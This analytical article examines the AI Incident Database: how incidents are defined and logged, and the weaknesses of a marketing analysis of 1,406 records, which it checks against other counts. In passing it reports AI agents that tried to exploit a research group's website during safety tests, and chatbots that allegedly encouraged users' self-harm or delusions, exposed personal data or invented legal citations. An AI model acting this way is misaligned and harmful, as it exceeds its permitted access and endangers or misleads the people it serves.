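# What an Analysis of 1,406 AI Incidents Shows About the Sources of AI Harm

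## What is an AI incident, and how does one enter the AI Incident Database?

An AI incident is an event in which, according to a public source, an AI system caused or nearly caused real-world harm. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and a phone scam that uses a cloned voice. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of such events. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs it, and its editors build it mainly from news reports. In spring 2026, the documentation-software company Paligo sorted 1,406 of the database's records by the kind of AI system involved and reported that about half concerned software with no physical machine attached. The meaning of that figure depends a good deal on what each record represents.

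### What counts as an incident

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Harm includes injury, psychological damage, financial loss, reputational damage, interference with civil liberties, and damage to institutions or the environment. It need not be severe, so a court filing that someone later had to correct or an unjustified account suspension can qualify. The editors normally leave out ordinary problems, such as a chatbot going offline for thousands of people or giving a wrong answer that nobody relies on.

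An event is near harm if an AI system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because the built-in safeguard worked. Anything more hypothetical, such as a paper showing that a type of model is open to attack, is an "issue", which the database keeps separate from incidents. The AIID borrowed the word "incident" from aviation, where an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life and an "incident" is an event that made an accident much more likely. The AIID uses "incident" for both, so its incident count includes deaths as well as close calls.

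Editors consider AI involved in a harm only if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only or main cause, and it need not have malfunctioned. For example, a scam that depends on a deepfake tool (software that imitates a real person in images, video or audio) counts even if the tool worked as its makers intended. But if a company's AI project leaks staff data through badly set access controls, the leak does not count because the AI did not help cause it.

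The word "alleged" reflects the editors' practice of recording what public sources claim, without investigating events or ruling on them. This is why so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". Atherton and McGregor tell editors to state an event directly if a company has admitted it or a court or regulator has formally found a violation. If a company has settled without admitting anything, the wrongdoing stays an allegation. Some records therefore rest on a judge's finding and others on a single complaint, but a simple count weights them equally.

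### Where the database came from

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, according to his *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). He modeled it on aviation. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), he argued that much of aviation's safety comes from a shared archive of past failures, and cited an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. AI developers had no such archive and kept repeating one another's mistakes. AIID records also have fixed numbers that anyone can cite, an idea McGregor took from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list in computer security, which numbers every publicly known software flaw.

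The AI Incident Database's first batch of incidents dates from 2019 and combined lists kept by Roman Yampolskiy, Catherine Olsson and Sam Yoon. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, Yoon took key words from the links already collected, searched Google for them, and read whatever looked relevant on the first three pages of results. The site opened to the public in November 2020 as a project of the Partnership on AI, which is funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil-society groups. McGregor and others later founded the Responsible AI Collaborative to look after the database.

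The parallel with aviation is limited. US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, and the aviation archive includes flight-log data and the findings of expert investigators. AI companies had no such duty when the AIID began, and McGregor notes that the reporting laws passed since then cover only the most serious cases. The AIID therefore holds incidents that the press and researchers had already written about, and its founders asked readers to treat it as a collection of "public incidents", not a record of everything that has gone wrong.

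The AI Incident Database is also a very small operation. McGregor, now executive director, and Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, are the only current incident editors listed on its *About* page. Atherton has submitted 902 new incidents by the site's count, around half of the total. The next named contributor, Khoa Lam, has submitted 93.

### From an arrest to record 1476

On 23 June 2021, Kimberlee Williams was with her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Lawton, Oklahoma, when police arrested her for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Maryland police had run a picture of the suspect from a bank's security camera through facial recognition software, which flagged Williams as a possible match. The police then obtained a warrant. She spent six months in jail in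 total.

The database had no record of this for almost five years. The ACLU then published an article on 14 April 2026, and an editor used it to create record 1476 on 3 May, according to the entry's note (AI Incident Database, 2026).

Anyone can submit an event, and the site encourages people to do so even when they are unsure that it qualifies. The submitter fills in a web form with the article's address, title, author, date and full text, marks it as evidence of an incident or only of an issue, and leaves the record number blank if the event seems new. An editor searches the existing records for the same event and then asks five questions. Was there a specific event? Is there an identifiable AI system? Did the system help cause what happened? Was there harm, or a credible near harm? Does at least one adequate source support the essentials? The Williams case passes fairly easily. It has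 a date and a named type of software, and without the false match the Maryland police would probably never have looked at a woman in Oklahoma.

The editor next writes a cautious title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, and fills in who built the system, who used it, whom it harmed and what the system was. The title in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1476* has the police "allegedly" relying on a facial recognition lead. The entry names three county police departments as deployers, meaning the organisations that put the system to use. For the developer it gives only a general class, "facial recognition system developers". That fits the editors' rule against guessing at a company that the sources do not name. (The current edition of the guide dates from October 2026, five months after this record, but it keeps the earlier edition's core distinctions.)

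Later coverage goes into the same record. The ACLU describes three administrative complaints against Maryland police departments over the arrest. If one leads to an official finding, the editors' rules call for adding it to record 1476 as another report or a response, rather than opening a new record. Record 1476 had one report when the database published it, while record 3, on the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, already had 18 in 2020. The database held more than 5,000 reports by January 2026, an average of between three and four per record (McGregor, 2026, *Funding the AIID*).

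### What a record's number tells you, and what it doesn't

A record's number shows when an editor added it, not when the event took place. Record 1475 concerns a suspected deepfake in April 2026 of an Indian politician, record 1476 the Williams arrest of 2021, and record 1477 a lost-puppy scam from January 2026. The event's date is in a separate field. If nobody can establish that date, the editors use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the article.

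Old events are often added to the database in batches. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how fake election videos from Kosovo led him to search back through the local press for earlier cases that the foreign media had missed. The search produced at least fifteen Kosovo records, all added between May and July 2026. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

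A single record can cover many victims. In mid-November 2026, the home page of the AI Incident Database showed record 1819, about a doctored video in which a Slovenian surgeon appears to endorse a parasite remedy, and record 1824, about a Taiwanese romance-scam ring. Prosecutors allege that the ring used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about $28 million), starting in 2022. Record 1585 covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake.

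The database's editors recognize that it can be hard to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database records the scandal as one incident, though one could argue that each family suffered its own. The paper describes a related difficulty with chatbots, where even a small rate of false answers can affect thousands of people among millions of users. The database calls such a repeat a "variant", meaning a separate event that involves the same system as an incident already on file and has similar causes and harm.

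The database has one record for Russia's use of AI in disinformation meant to erode Western support for Ukraine, and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, from a Russian disinformation campaign. The current rules allow both broad and narrow records when each is useful by itself. The number of records a given amount of harm produces therefore depends partly on an editor's choice, and I don't expect any rule to remove that choice entirely.

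### How large the database is

Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 ends at record 1361, and the one for February to April runs from 1362 to 1470. A total of 1,406 is therefore about what the whole database held at some point in that second period. Record 1406 itself concerns fake footage from the opening of the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, so the numbering cannot have got that far before the very end of February. (Record numbers and the count of records can differ slightly, since editors retire duplicates.)

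By mid-November 2026, the database had grown by about 30% from 1,406 incidents, and its numbering had reached 1828. Record 1828 describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by acting on websites, accounts or other software) that tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI during another firm's safety tests.

### Taxonomies, and how few records people have classified by hand

The basic record has no field that classifies events as "software" or "machine". That classification comes from a taxonomy, a fixed set of questions and labels that someone applies across records. McGregor deliberately left taxonomies to outside groups because the Partnership on AI's members disagreed too much to settle on one. Each group could build its own, and readers could compare them.

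The two most prominent taxonomies have been CSET, which covers harm, and Goals, Methods, and Failures, which covers the technical causes of failures. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the first, and its current edition, CSETv1, replaced CSETv0. When Paeth and colleagues counted for a 2025 conference paper, the database had just over 750 incidents. Of these, 214 (a little over a quarter) had CSETv1 labels and 188 had Goals, Methods, and Failures labels. The same 214 records would make up about 12% of the database today.

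Hand classification is slow because two CSET annotators label each record independently, others review their work, and CSET checks a random selection again before publication. Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it.

CSET also has a stricter idea of harm than the database's editors do. As the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page sets it out, AI harm needs four things:

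1. an entity that experienced
2. a harm event or harm issue, which
3. one can link directly to a consequence of the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

All four must be present, and according to the page, not every incident in the database meets the test. The AIID's editors require only that the system played an important role, whereas CSET requires a direct link to the system's behaviour and uses its own definition of an AI system.

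The choice of definition affects some sectors' counts more than others. Among the records that CSET classified, keeping only the cases that meet its definition reduces the count for information and communication from 82 to 59, and for transport and storage from 28 to 21, a similar proportion. Two other sectors lose a larger share: arts, entertainment and recreation drops from 35 to 19, and education from 15 to 6. These numbers are small, but they show that a ranking of AI harms by sector can depend on the definition of harm used.

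People have labelled only a few hundred of the records by hand, so describing all of them requires a faster method. Researchers at MIT, for instance, use large language models to sort AIID reports under five taxonomies. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight such models with expert human reviewers to test whether the models classify as consistently as people do.

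## What did the analysis of 1,406 incidents report, and can its figures be checked?

Paligo's *The Anatomy of Harmful AI* used a keyword search to sort records that nobody had labelled by hand. The company published the analysis on its website on 30 March 2026 and announced it in a press release on 23 April. Summaries circulated into May.

Paligo is a Swedish company that sells software for writing and managing technical documentation. Jonathan Björkman, the named author, is a digital PR and content specialist who works with the company on press coverage, content writing and search engine visibility. The page ends with five tips for preparing content for AI systems, including "structured authoring" and keeping one authoritative version of each text, which is the kind of work Paligo's product is for. A later press release, Paligo's *AI errors hitting business finances and delaying projects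 globally* (2026), also covered AI errors, with seven in ten respondents reporting materially wrong AI answers or actions at least monthly. The analysis is marketing and comes with much less documentation than a research paper normally would, though its commercial motive doesn't make the figures wrong.

### The main results

*Most AI harm comes from software, not robots, 1,400 incidents show* (2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, came out the same day as the press release and gives several of the figures to one decimal place. The table combines the two sources.

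| Sorted by | Published shares of the 1,406 records |
|---|---|
| System type | Software-only 49%; vehicles and mobile robots 15.1%; consumer devices 9.3%; weapons systems 1.9% |
| Sector | Information and communication 25%; transport and storage 13%; arts, entertainment and recreation 11%; public administration and defence 11% |
| Type of harm | Physical safety 20%; financial loss 16%; psychological harm 14%; civil liberties violations 13% |
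| Deployer | Unidentified scammers 15.1%; OpenAI 4.6%; Google 4.2%; Facebook 3.8%; Tesla 3.1%; Meta 2.9% |
| Harmed group | General public 26%; democracy and elections 18.1%; social media users 12.7%; named politicians and public figures 5%; students 4.9% |

Paligo notes that each figure is the share of incidents in which its researchers identified a category, and does not measure how much harm that category caused. Some categories overlap, so one incident can count under several. Paligo also notes that a company's presence in a record does not mean that anyone has found it liable, and attributes the prominence of OpenAI, Google and Facebook largely to how widely people use their systems.

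Paligo calls all 1,406 events "harmful AI incidents", which is too strong because the database also accepts near misses. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, which covers roughly 100 records using the older of Georgetown's two sets of labels, annotators judged that harm had occurred in 41 records and nearly occurred in 15. They could not tell in the other 44.

The ranking of deployers depends partly on how the database names companies. Paligo's list has separate entries for Facebook and Meta, although Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021. Their combined share is between 3.8%, if every Meta record also names Facebook, and 6.7%, if none does. A combined share above 4.6% would put them ahead of OpenAI. The separate entries probably come from the database, since Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to merge a parent company with its subsidiary.

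PPC Land and Paligo also describe the largest group of deployers differently. PPC Land calls the 15.1% "unknown scammers and fraudsters". Paligo describes the group more broadly, as incidents it could not attribute to any named organisation, most of which involved cloned voices or investment fraud.

### How "software-only" became "chatbots"

Paligo does not report what share of incidents involved chatbots, recommendation systems or automated publishing tools. It classifies each incident by the type of physical object involved, such as a vehicle, consumer device or weapon, or as software-only if there was none. The only software-only case it describes is a $439,000 report with made-up academic citations that the consultancy Deloitte submitted to the Australian government.

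The first sentence of PPC Land's article explains "software" as chatbots, recommendation engines, automated publishing tools and deepfake platforms, a list that may come from Paligo's press release. These are fine as examples of what software-only can include. But the article later calls recommendation engines one of the "four primary software-only system types", which implies a ranking within software that Paligo has not published.

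PPC Land then advertised the article in a Mastodon post claiming that chatbots, recommendation engines and deepfakes "dominate the incident record". A language model wrote PulseAugur's *AI harm stems from software, not robots, study finds* from that post alone, and its summary called the three technologies, which had first been listed as examples, "the most frequent culprits".

PPC Land's headline also changed the claim. "Most AI harm" suggests more than half of all harm, but 49% of 1,406 is about 689 incidents, which is slightly under half, and the figure doesn't measure how much harm each incident caused. PPC Land also tells businesses that the harm "most likely to materialize" is a chatbot inventing a refund policy, not a self-driving car collision. That likelihood depends on how much people use each system, and Paligo's analysis has no data on use.

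The closest figure for chatbots is ChatGPT's 4.3%, or about 60 records, compared with about 212 for vehicles and mobile robots. Other chatbots would have to account for about 150 more records for the chatbot total to exceed that. They may, but Paligo has published nothing that shows it. Also, not every ChatGPT record is about a conversation that went wrong. Record 443, listed on the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page, concerns criminals who used ChatGPT to write malicious software.

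Social media platforms appear in 19% of incidents. The database's editors tag a platform even when it only carried the harmful material, so this figure is not the share of recommendation systems. Atherton and McGregor list social media platforms as an implicated system whenever one "carries or mediates an incident". One of Paligo's examples is a scam that used deepfake videos of the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest to promote a fake cryptocurrency investment on social media. Such a record can count towards the 19% even if no ranking algorithm did anything unusual.

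The 19% may also have a different base from the 49%. Paligo describes it as a share of "incidents where a system was implicated", which could mean only the records with the system field filled in. That field is often empty in older records, and the editors' rules don't require anyone to fill it in later.

The software-only label also leaves out some systems that most people would call chatbots. Paligo's examples of consumer devices include Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which recommended a dangerous electrical challenge to a ten-year-old girl. The failure was in Alexa's answer, and if an app had given the same answer, the incident would presumably have counted as software-only.

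Much of the software share probably has little to do with chatbots or recommendation systems. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident Timeline* attributes around half of reported incidents to tools that generate images, video or voices.

### What the percentages rest on

Paligo explains its method in a few sentences. Its researchers used the database's existing classifications and ran a keyword analysis on records that had none.

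Paligo does not name the taxonomy it used for system types, but it probably started from CSETv0, which has similar labels. CSETv0 has a field for the physical system involved, and the AI Incident Database lists its most common values as "software only", "vehicle/mobile robot" and "consumer device". CSETv0 also treats public administration and defence as a single sector, as Paligo does. The later edition, CSETv1, separates the two and has no software-only label; it records instead whether the incident took place in a domain with physical objects. The AI Incident Database also holds MIT labels for about 988 records, but those classify the risk and its cause, not the kind of machine.

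CSETv0 covers only about 100 records, or about 7% of the 1,406. Later annotation did not cover the rest. CSET applied CSETv1 to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped. For about 1,300 records, Paligo must therefore have either assigned a system type by keyword or left the record without one. Its page does not give the keywords, the rule for records that match two categories, the category of each record, or any test of the keywords against human judgement.

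Comparing Paligo's shares with the CSETv0 counts gives some idea of what happened. CSETv0 covers about 100 records, so its counts are roughly percentages.

| Category | Paligo (%) | CSETv0 (records out of about 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Sector: information and communication | 25 | 26 |
| Sector: transport and storage | 13 | 13 |
| Sector: arts, entertainment and recreation | 11 | 13 |
| Sector: public administration and defence | 11 | 12 |
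| System: software-only | 49 | 66 |
| System: vehicle or mobile robot | 15.1 | 16 |
| System: consumer device | 9.3 | 7 |
| Harm: physical health or safety | 20 | 17 |
| Harm: financial | 16 | 12 |
| Harm: psychological | 14 | 18 |
| Harm: civil liberties | 13 | 16 |

The sector shares are almost the same. Perhaps Paligo calculated them largely from the records with CSETv0 labels and left the rest out. Alternatively, its keywords may have produced a similar mix across the whole database by chance. The former seems somewhat more likely, because the kinds of incident in the database have changed so much that one would expect the sectors to have moved too. CSETv1 is a worse match: information and communication has 31% of its sector labels, and arts and entertainment comes ahead of transport. None of this is conclusive, and Paligo could settle it by giving the number of records behind each percentage.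 (Its text is not entirely consistent on this sector either. It gives information and communication 25% of incidents, and then writes that one in five were "within IT".)

Among system types, however, the software-only share is 17 percentage points lower in Paligo's analysis than in CSETv0. PPC Land reports shares of 15.1% for vehicles, 1.9% for weapons and 9.3% for consumer devices, and these decimals allow a limited check on where the figures came from. In a set of exactly 100 records, every share would be a whole number, and other small sets allow only certain decimals. With 106 records, for example, 16 vehicles would make 15.1% and 2 weapons would make 1.9%, but 9 consumer devices would make 8.5% and 10 would make 9.4%, so 9.3% is impossible. The smallest set in which all three shares can occur has 258 records. So if the three shares have the same base, and PPC Land copied them correctly,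 they cannot come from the CSETv0 records alone. Paligo presumably classified the other records by keyword.

### How a keyword can misfile a record

Record 622 in the database is titled "Chevrolet Dealer Chatbot Agrees to Sell Tahoe for $1". A Tahoe is a large car, but the AI system is a chatbot on a dealer's website. A person filling in the physical-system field would easily choose software-only, because the AI didn't control a vehicle.

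Suppose one keyword rule assigns a record to "vehicles" if it contains a word such as "Chevrolet", "car" or "vehicle", and another assigns it to software-only if it contains "chatbot". Record 622 matches both. If the search stops at the first match, running the vehicle rule first puts the chatbot in the same category as self-driving cars, while running the software rule first classifies it correctly. If both rules apply, the record counts twice, which Paligo's note about overlapping categories would allow. The reverse error is also possible, for example when an article about a car crash discusses the car's "software".

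Paligo's rules may or may not have misfiled this record. Careful rules would avoid the mistake, perhaps by searching only for phrases such as "self-driving" or only in the field for implicated systems. The usual way to find out how often a set of rules goes wrong is to have people label a random sample of a few hundred records and report how often their labels match the rules' labels.

The database's own fields have such problems too. Record 622 in the AI Incident Database lists ChatGPT as a deployer, although ChatGPT is a product. Atherton and McGregor class product names in company fields as a high priority for cleanup. Until editors fix them, a simple count of deployers will include some entries that are not deployers.

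### The missing quarter

The four system types with published shares add up to 75.3%, which leaves 24.7%, or about 347 records. Some of these involve security cameras or medical systems, which PPC Land names as physical categories without giving a figure for either. They can't account for many of the 347, because Paligo describes software as almost twice as common as all physical systems combined, and vehicles, consumer devices and weapons already make up 26.3%. A quarter of the database, or slightly less, therefore has no published system type. If some records count under two types, that share is larger.

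Most of these records probably matched no keyword, and there is some reason to think that a large part of them involve only software. News reports about hardware tend to include obvious words such as "car", "robot" or "drone", but reporters rarely write that no physical machine was involved. A keyword search would therefore find most of the vehicle incidents and miss many of the software ones. The comparison with CSETv0 fits this pattern, since the two vehicle shares are nearly equal (15.1% and 16%) while the software share is much lower in Paligo's analysis.

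Paligo's headline figure may well be too low. If the unexplained records all involved software, software's share would rise to about 74%. Leaving those records out would put software at 65%, very close to the 66% in CSETv0, although it would also raise vehicles to 20%.

The order of the categories is much more reliable than the percentages. Even if every unexplained record concerned a vehicle, vehicles would reach only 40%, still behind software's 49%. For misfiling alone to reverse the order, about 240 of the 689 software records would have to be misfiled vehicle records, and it's hard to see how even a crude set of keywords could misfile that many. So software-only systems almost certainly appear in more records than vehicles and mobile robots. The analysis did not count chatbots, so it can't show whether the same is true of them.

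### Which figures other people can check

In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) offered weekly snapshots of the complete database for anyone to download. A researcher could use a snapshot from March 2026 to recount the deployers and harmed groups, since each record has fields for them. The counts would still differ somewhat from Paligo's, because Paligo must have grouped many separate tags under headings such as "democracy and elections". The system types would be harder to reproduce without the keywords.

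*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), an independent study, provides a rough check on two of the deployer figures. It analyses all 962 incidents that the database held on 10 March 2025 and sorts them by who built and used the system. Two of the researchers read each description to label the harmed groups, and checked each other's labels.

They found 41 Tesla crashes that harmed users. A year later, Paligo listed Tesla as the deployer in 3.1% of incidents, or about 44 records. Paligo's count includes any type of incident, not only crashes that harmed users, but the two counts are close enough to make a gross error unlikely.

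The figures for unidentified deployers are further apart. Richards and colleagues found that neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of incidents, and that 80% of those involved deepfakes. Paligo's figure is 15.1%. A higher figure is expected because Paligo needed only the deployer to be unknown. Paligo would count an unidentified scammer who used a well-known company's voice generator, but Richards and colleagues would not. More deepfake scams had also entered the database by 2026. The published totals are not enough to tell how much of the difference comes from each cause.

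Such agreement shows that Paligo read the database more or less correctly, but not that the database is representative. According to McGregor, people at the Partnership on AI's member organisations reported much of the original data, which helped put Google, Facebook and Amazon among the most reported companies. Google was a responsible party in 19 of the CSETv0 records, against 4.2% of Paligo's. The fall is probably due more to who was submitting incidents, and to the arrival of so many anonymous scams, than to any change at Google.

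### Why physical safety comes first

Physical safety is the most common type of harm, at 20%, even though half the incidents involve no physical machine. PPC Land attributes this to the many ways software failures lead to real-world danger, such as wrong medical guidance and dangerous product recommendations. One such case is record 1375, which concerns a school shooting in British Columbia whose suspect had earlier described gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned the account but had not alerted the police.

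But the figures don't require this explanation. Physical safety accounts for about 281 records, or 20%, while vehicles, consumer devices and weapons together account for about 370, so hardware could in principle account for every physical-safety record. Paligo describes vehicles and mobile robots as the category most associated with injury and death. If every record in that category involved physical safety, it alone would cover three quarters of the 20%. Physical safety could then be the most common type of harm even though software dominates the records, because software failures can be spread across financial, psychological, political and civil-liberties harm.

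The ranking also depends on which types of harm are included. In CSETv0, physical harm came third with 17 records, behind psychological harm with 18 and harm to social or political systems with 19. (An earlier summary of the same annotation project, the AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, put physical health and safety higher, at 24% of incidents, while social and political, psychological and civil-liberties harms together made up more than half.) Paligo's four leading types do not include social or political harm, but it lists "democracy and elections" as a harmed group in 18.1% of incidents, more than the 16% for financial loss. If Paligo had treated damage to elections as a type of harm, it might have ranked close to physical safety, which came first.

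A cross-tabulation of harm type by system type would show how many of the 281 physical-safety records are software-only, and so how much physical harm comes from software. If the number is 30, the physical harm comes overwhelmingly from machines, and PPC Land's explanation covers only a small remainder. If it is 150, software is the larger source even of physical harm. Paligo must have the data for this table, since it assigned both labels, but it has published only the totals.

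Other people could produce something similar from CSETv0, which has both fields for the same records, although its 17 cases of physical harm are too few to divide up with much confidence. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate every incident in the database on 13 types of harm, each at five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker also classifies incidents by the AI system's main purpose, which is not the same as hardware but would separate self-driving systems from conversational ones. The severity levels would also separate a chatbot that contributed to a death from one that caused a bruise, whereas a plain count of "physical safety" puts both in the same row.

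### Software was ahead before ChatGPT

CSETv0 also suggests that software-only systems outnumbered vehicles and mobile robots before modern chatbots existed. When McGregor announced the taxonomy on 8 July 2021, CSET had already applied it to every incident in the database. That was almost 17 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The 100 or so records on the current CSETv0 page are probably still that first set, given their number. If so, software-only systems already led by 66 records to 16 in July 2021. The database included a few older chatbots by then, but too few to explain that lead.

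The software was different in 2021. The applications CSET's annotators tagged most often were decision support, with 10 incidents, and recommendation engines and autonomous driving, with 9 each. Facial recognition and image recognition had 8 each. Typically, a system ranked, scored or identified people incorrectly. The annotators classed 72 incidents as accidents, meaning that the system behaved in a way its operators did not expect, and only 4 as deliberate or expected. By March 2026, the largest group of deployers in Paligo's count was unidentified people, most of them apparently using AI for fraud, and in those cases the software often did what its user wanted.

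## Do other counts find that chatbots are the largest source?

None of the main independent counts finds that chatbots are the largest source of reported AI harm. In the two that sort the AI Incident Database's own records, generated images, voices and video are the largest source. The best support for the claim comes from a study of generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, audio or video), in which text generators account for 44% of incidents, but images, video and audio together account for nearly the same share. The claim has more support when chatbots are compared only with robots and self-driving cars, especially if the count includes the false citations and quotations that chatbots have put into court filings and reports.

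### Two quarters of new records, sorted by the editor

Atherton, the database's lead editor, sorted the 109 records added to the database between February and April 2026 into eleven groups by theme, and the 148 added from May to July into ten. Of these 257 records, 212 have numbers above 1406, so most are newer than the ones Paligo analysed.

| Group | Feb–Apr | May–Jul | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
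| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 | 49 |
| Political manipulation | 16 | 25 | 41 |
| Faulty legal and other formal documents | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| Physical systems | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Chatbot conversations | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Policing, public services and other institutional decisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |
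| Gambling, pricing, hiring and profiling | 3 | 5 | 8 |

(The table combines two of the earlier groups, agent failures and cybersecurity, because the later roundup has a single group for both. It also pairs the earlier group on gambling with the later one on pricing and employment.)

Chatbot conversations rank eighth of the ten groups, with 20 records (8%), compared with 25 for physical systems. The group covers cases in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged a user's self-harm, delusions or violence, along with some cases of dangerous advice and poor customer support.

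But many of the errors in documents also came from chatbots. In a case against Frontier Airlines, for example, a court sanctioned a lawyer over citation errors from ChatGPT. Adding all 29 document records to the 20 conversations brings the chatbot total to 49, the same as scams.

At least three of the 49 records in the chatbot group don't concern chatbots: a system that misread graduates' names at an Arizona college, a fake screenshot of text messages that reportedly put a Florida woman in jail, and an AI-generated video allegedly linked to a teenager's suicide. At least four chatbot records are in other groups. In one, xAI's chatbot Grok reportedly revealed a performer's legal name. In another, an English police force reportedly relied on false information from Microsoft's Copilot, and in the other two, chatbots misjudged real images from the war in Iran. Moving all seven gives chatbots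 50 records, one more than scams, so which group comes first depends on a handful of filing decisions.

At least six of the 25 records counted under physical systems involve neither a robot nor a vehicle with automated driving. Two concern surgical navigation systems, one a hospital's sepsis alert and one Google's earthquake warnings. In the other two, route-finding software sent a bus to a low bridge and a delivery van onto tidal mudflats. That leaves at most 19 records for robots, self-driving vehicles and driver assistance. Chatbot conversations, without the suicide linked to a video, also come to at most 19. So chatbots roughly tie with these machines if one counts only conversations, and lead by about 50 to 19 if one also counts document errors.

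Anyone who combines the chatbot groups should also combine the groups that consist mainly of generated images, voices and video, which are scams, political manipulation and sexual abuse. Together these have 113 records, which is 44% of the total and more than twice the broad count for chatbots. Some of the 113 don't involve fakes, but the privacy group contains other records that do, such as a picture that reportedly misled South Korean authorities searching for an escaped wolf.

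Atherton's warning not to read such groupings as a measure of frequency applies here, because the editors' choice of what to research is enough to change the ranking. Fourteen of the 41 political records come from the search through Kosovo's local press, and without them political manipulation would have 27 records and fall behind faulty documents. The same quarter's work brought in some chatbot harms that the press had reported earlier and a batch of self-driving vehicle incidents, which may explain much of the rise in physical systems from 7 records to 18. Several incidents involving AI agents from late July missed the cutoff, so the count for agents is probably a little low.

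### A language model's sorting of the whole database

The MIT tracker covers every record in the database and gives a similar result. According to MIT, reports involving systems that make video, voices or images have risen sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of reported incidents. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article based on the tracker, says that autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems named most often in reports before 2023. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video alone have outnumbered those linked to all three combined.

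Booth also reports that "computer human interaction", a category that includes chatbot harms such as cases of psychosis linked to ChatGPT, rose in 2025. But reports of malicious actors using AI grew the most, to eight times their 2022 level.

The company Arcola AI built and runs the software behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The software uses a language model to classify each record from its attached news reports, for example by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm and whether the harm was intentional.

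MIT compared such models with human experts in a small pilot study. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on ten incidents and classified them under five taxonomies, using the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels, which the researchers compared with the answers of eight models. On harm severity, the broad type of risk and the cause of harm, several models agreed with the final labels at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. On the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four of the eight did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions for that taxonomy, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five taxonomies.

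The human level is not a very demanding standard, though. The reviewers' agreement score on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test covered ten incidents, so on three of the taxonomies, where each incident has a single label, one changed answer moves the rate of agreement by ten percentage points. The researchers used those same incidents both to improve the instructions and to measure the improvement. They plan a larger study that holds back some incidents to check performance.

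The figure of around half depends on the label for a system's main purpose, which the pilot didn't test. That label is probably easier to get right than severity, since a reporter writing about a deepfake usually identifies it as one. The 44% from Atherton's groupings is also fairly close to half. But both counts come from the same database, so their agreement is evidence only that the sorting is roughly right.

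### 499 incidents involving generative AI

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository, another collection that people review by hand. They kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers labelled each incident by the system's output, who was harmed, the kind of harm and what went wrong. They trained together on a tenth of the incidents, labelled the rest separately, and met to resolve every disagreement.

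| Output of the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 219 | 44% |
| Images | 93 | 19% |
| Video | 76 | 15% |
| Audio | 49 | 10% |
| More than one kind | 62 | 12% |

Text accounts for 219 incidents, far more than any other single kind of output. This is the strongest evidence in any of the counts that chatbots are the largest source. But the size of the lead depends on counting images, video and audio separately, since together they account for 218. Text generators are also a broader class than chatbots, and the researchers counted computer code as text. The study left out every other kind of AI, so it can't compare chatbots with vehicles or recommendation systems.

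Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system. Typical victims are people whose face or voice a stranger has copied, or magazines flooded with AI-written submissions. The largest category of harm, with 178 cases, covers impersonation and the loss of control over one's work or likeness. All but one of those cases harmed people or organisations other than the user.

Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which the great majority of incidents harmed the person using the system and most of the harm was not malicious. They attribute the difference to generative AI. That's plausible, but the earlier team also used language models to label incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

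Malicious use was the most common problem, occurring in 198 incidents (40%). Hallucination, where a system presents false information as fact, contributed to 56 (11%). Hallucination was a common problem with text, while malicious use was the most common problem with every other kind of output.

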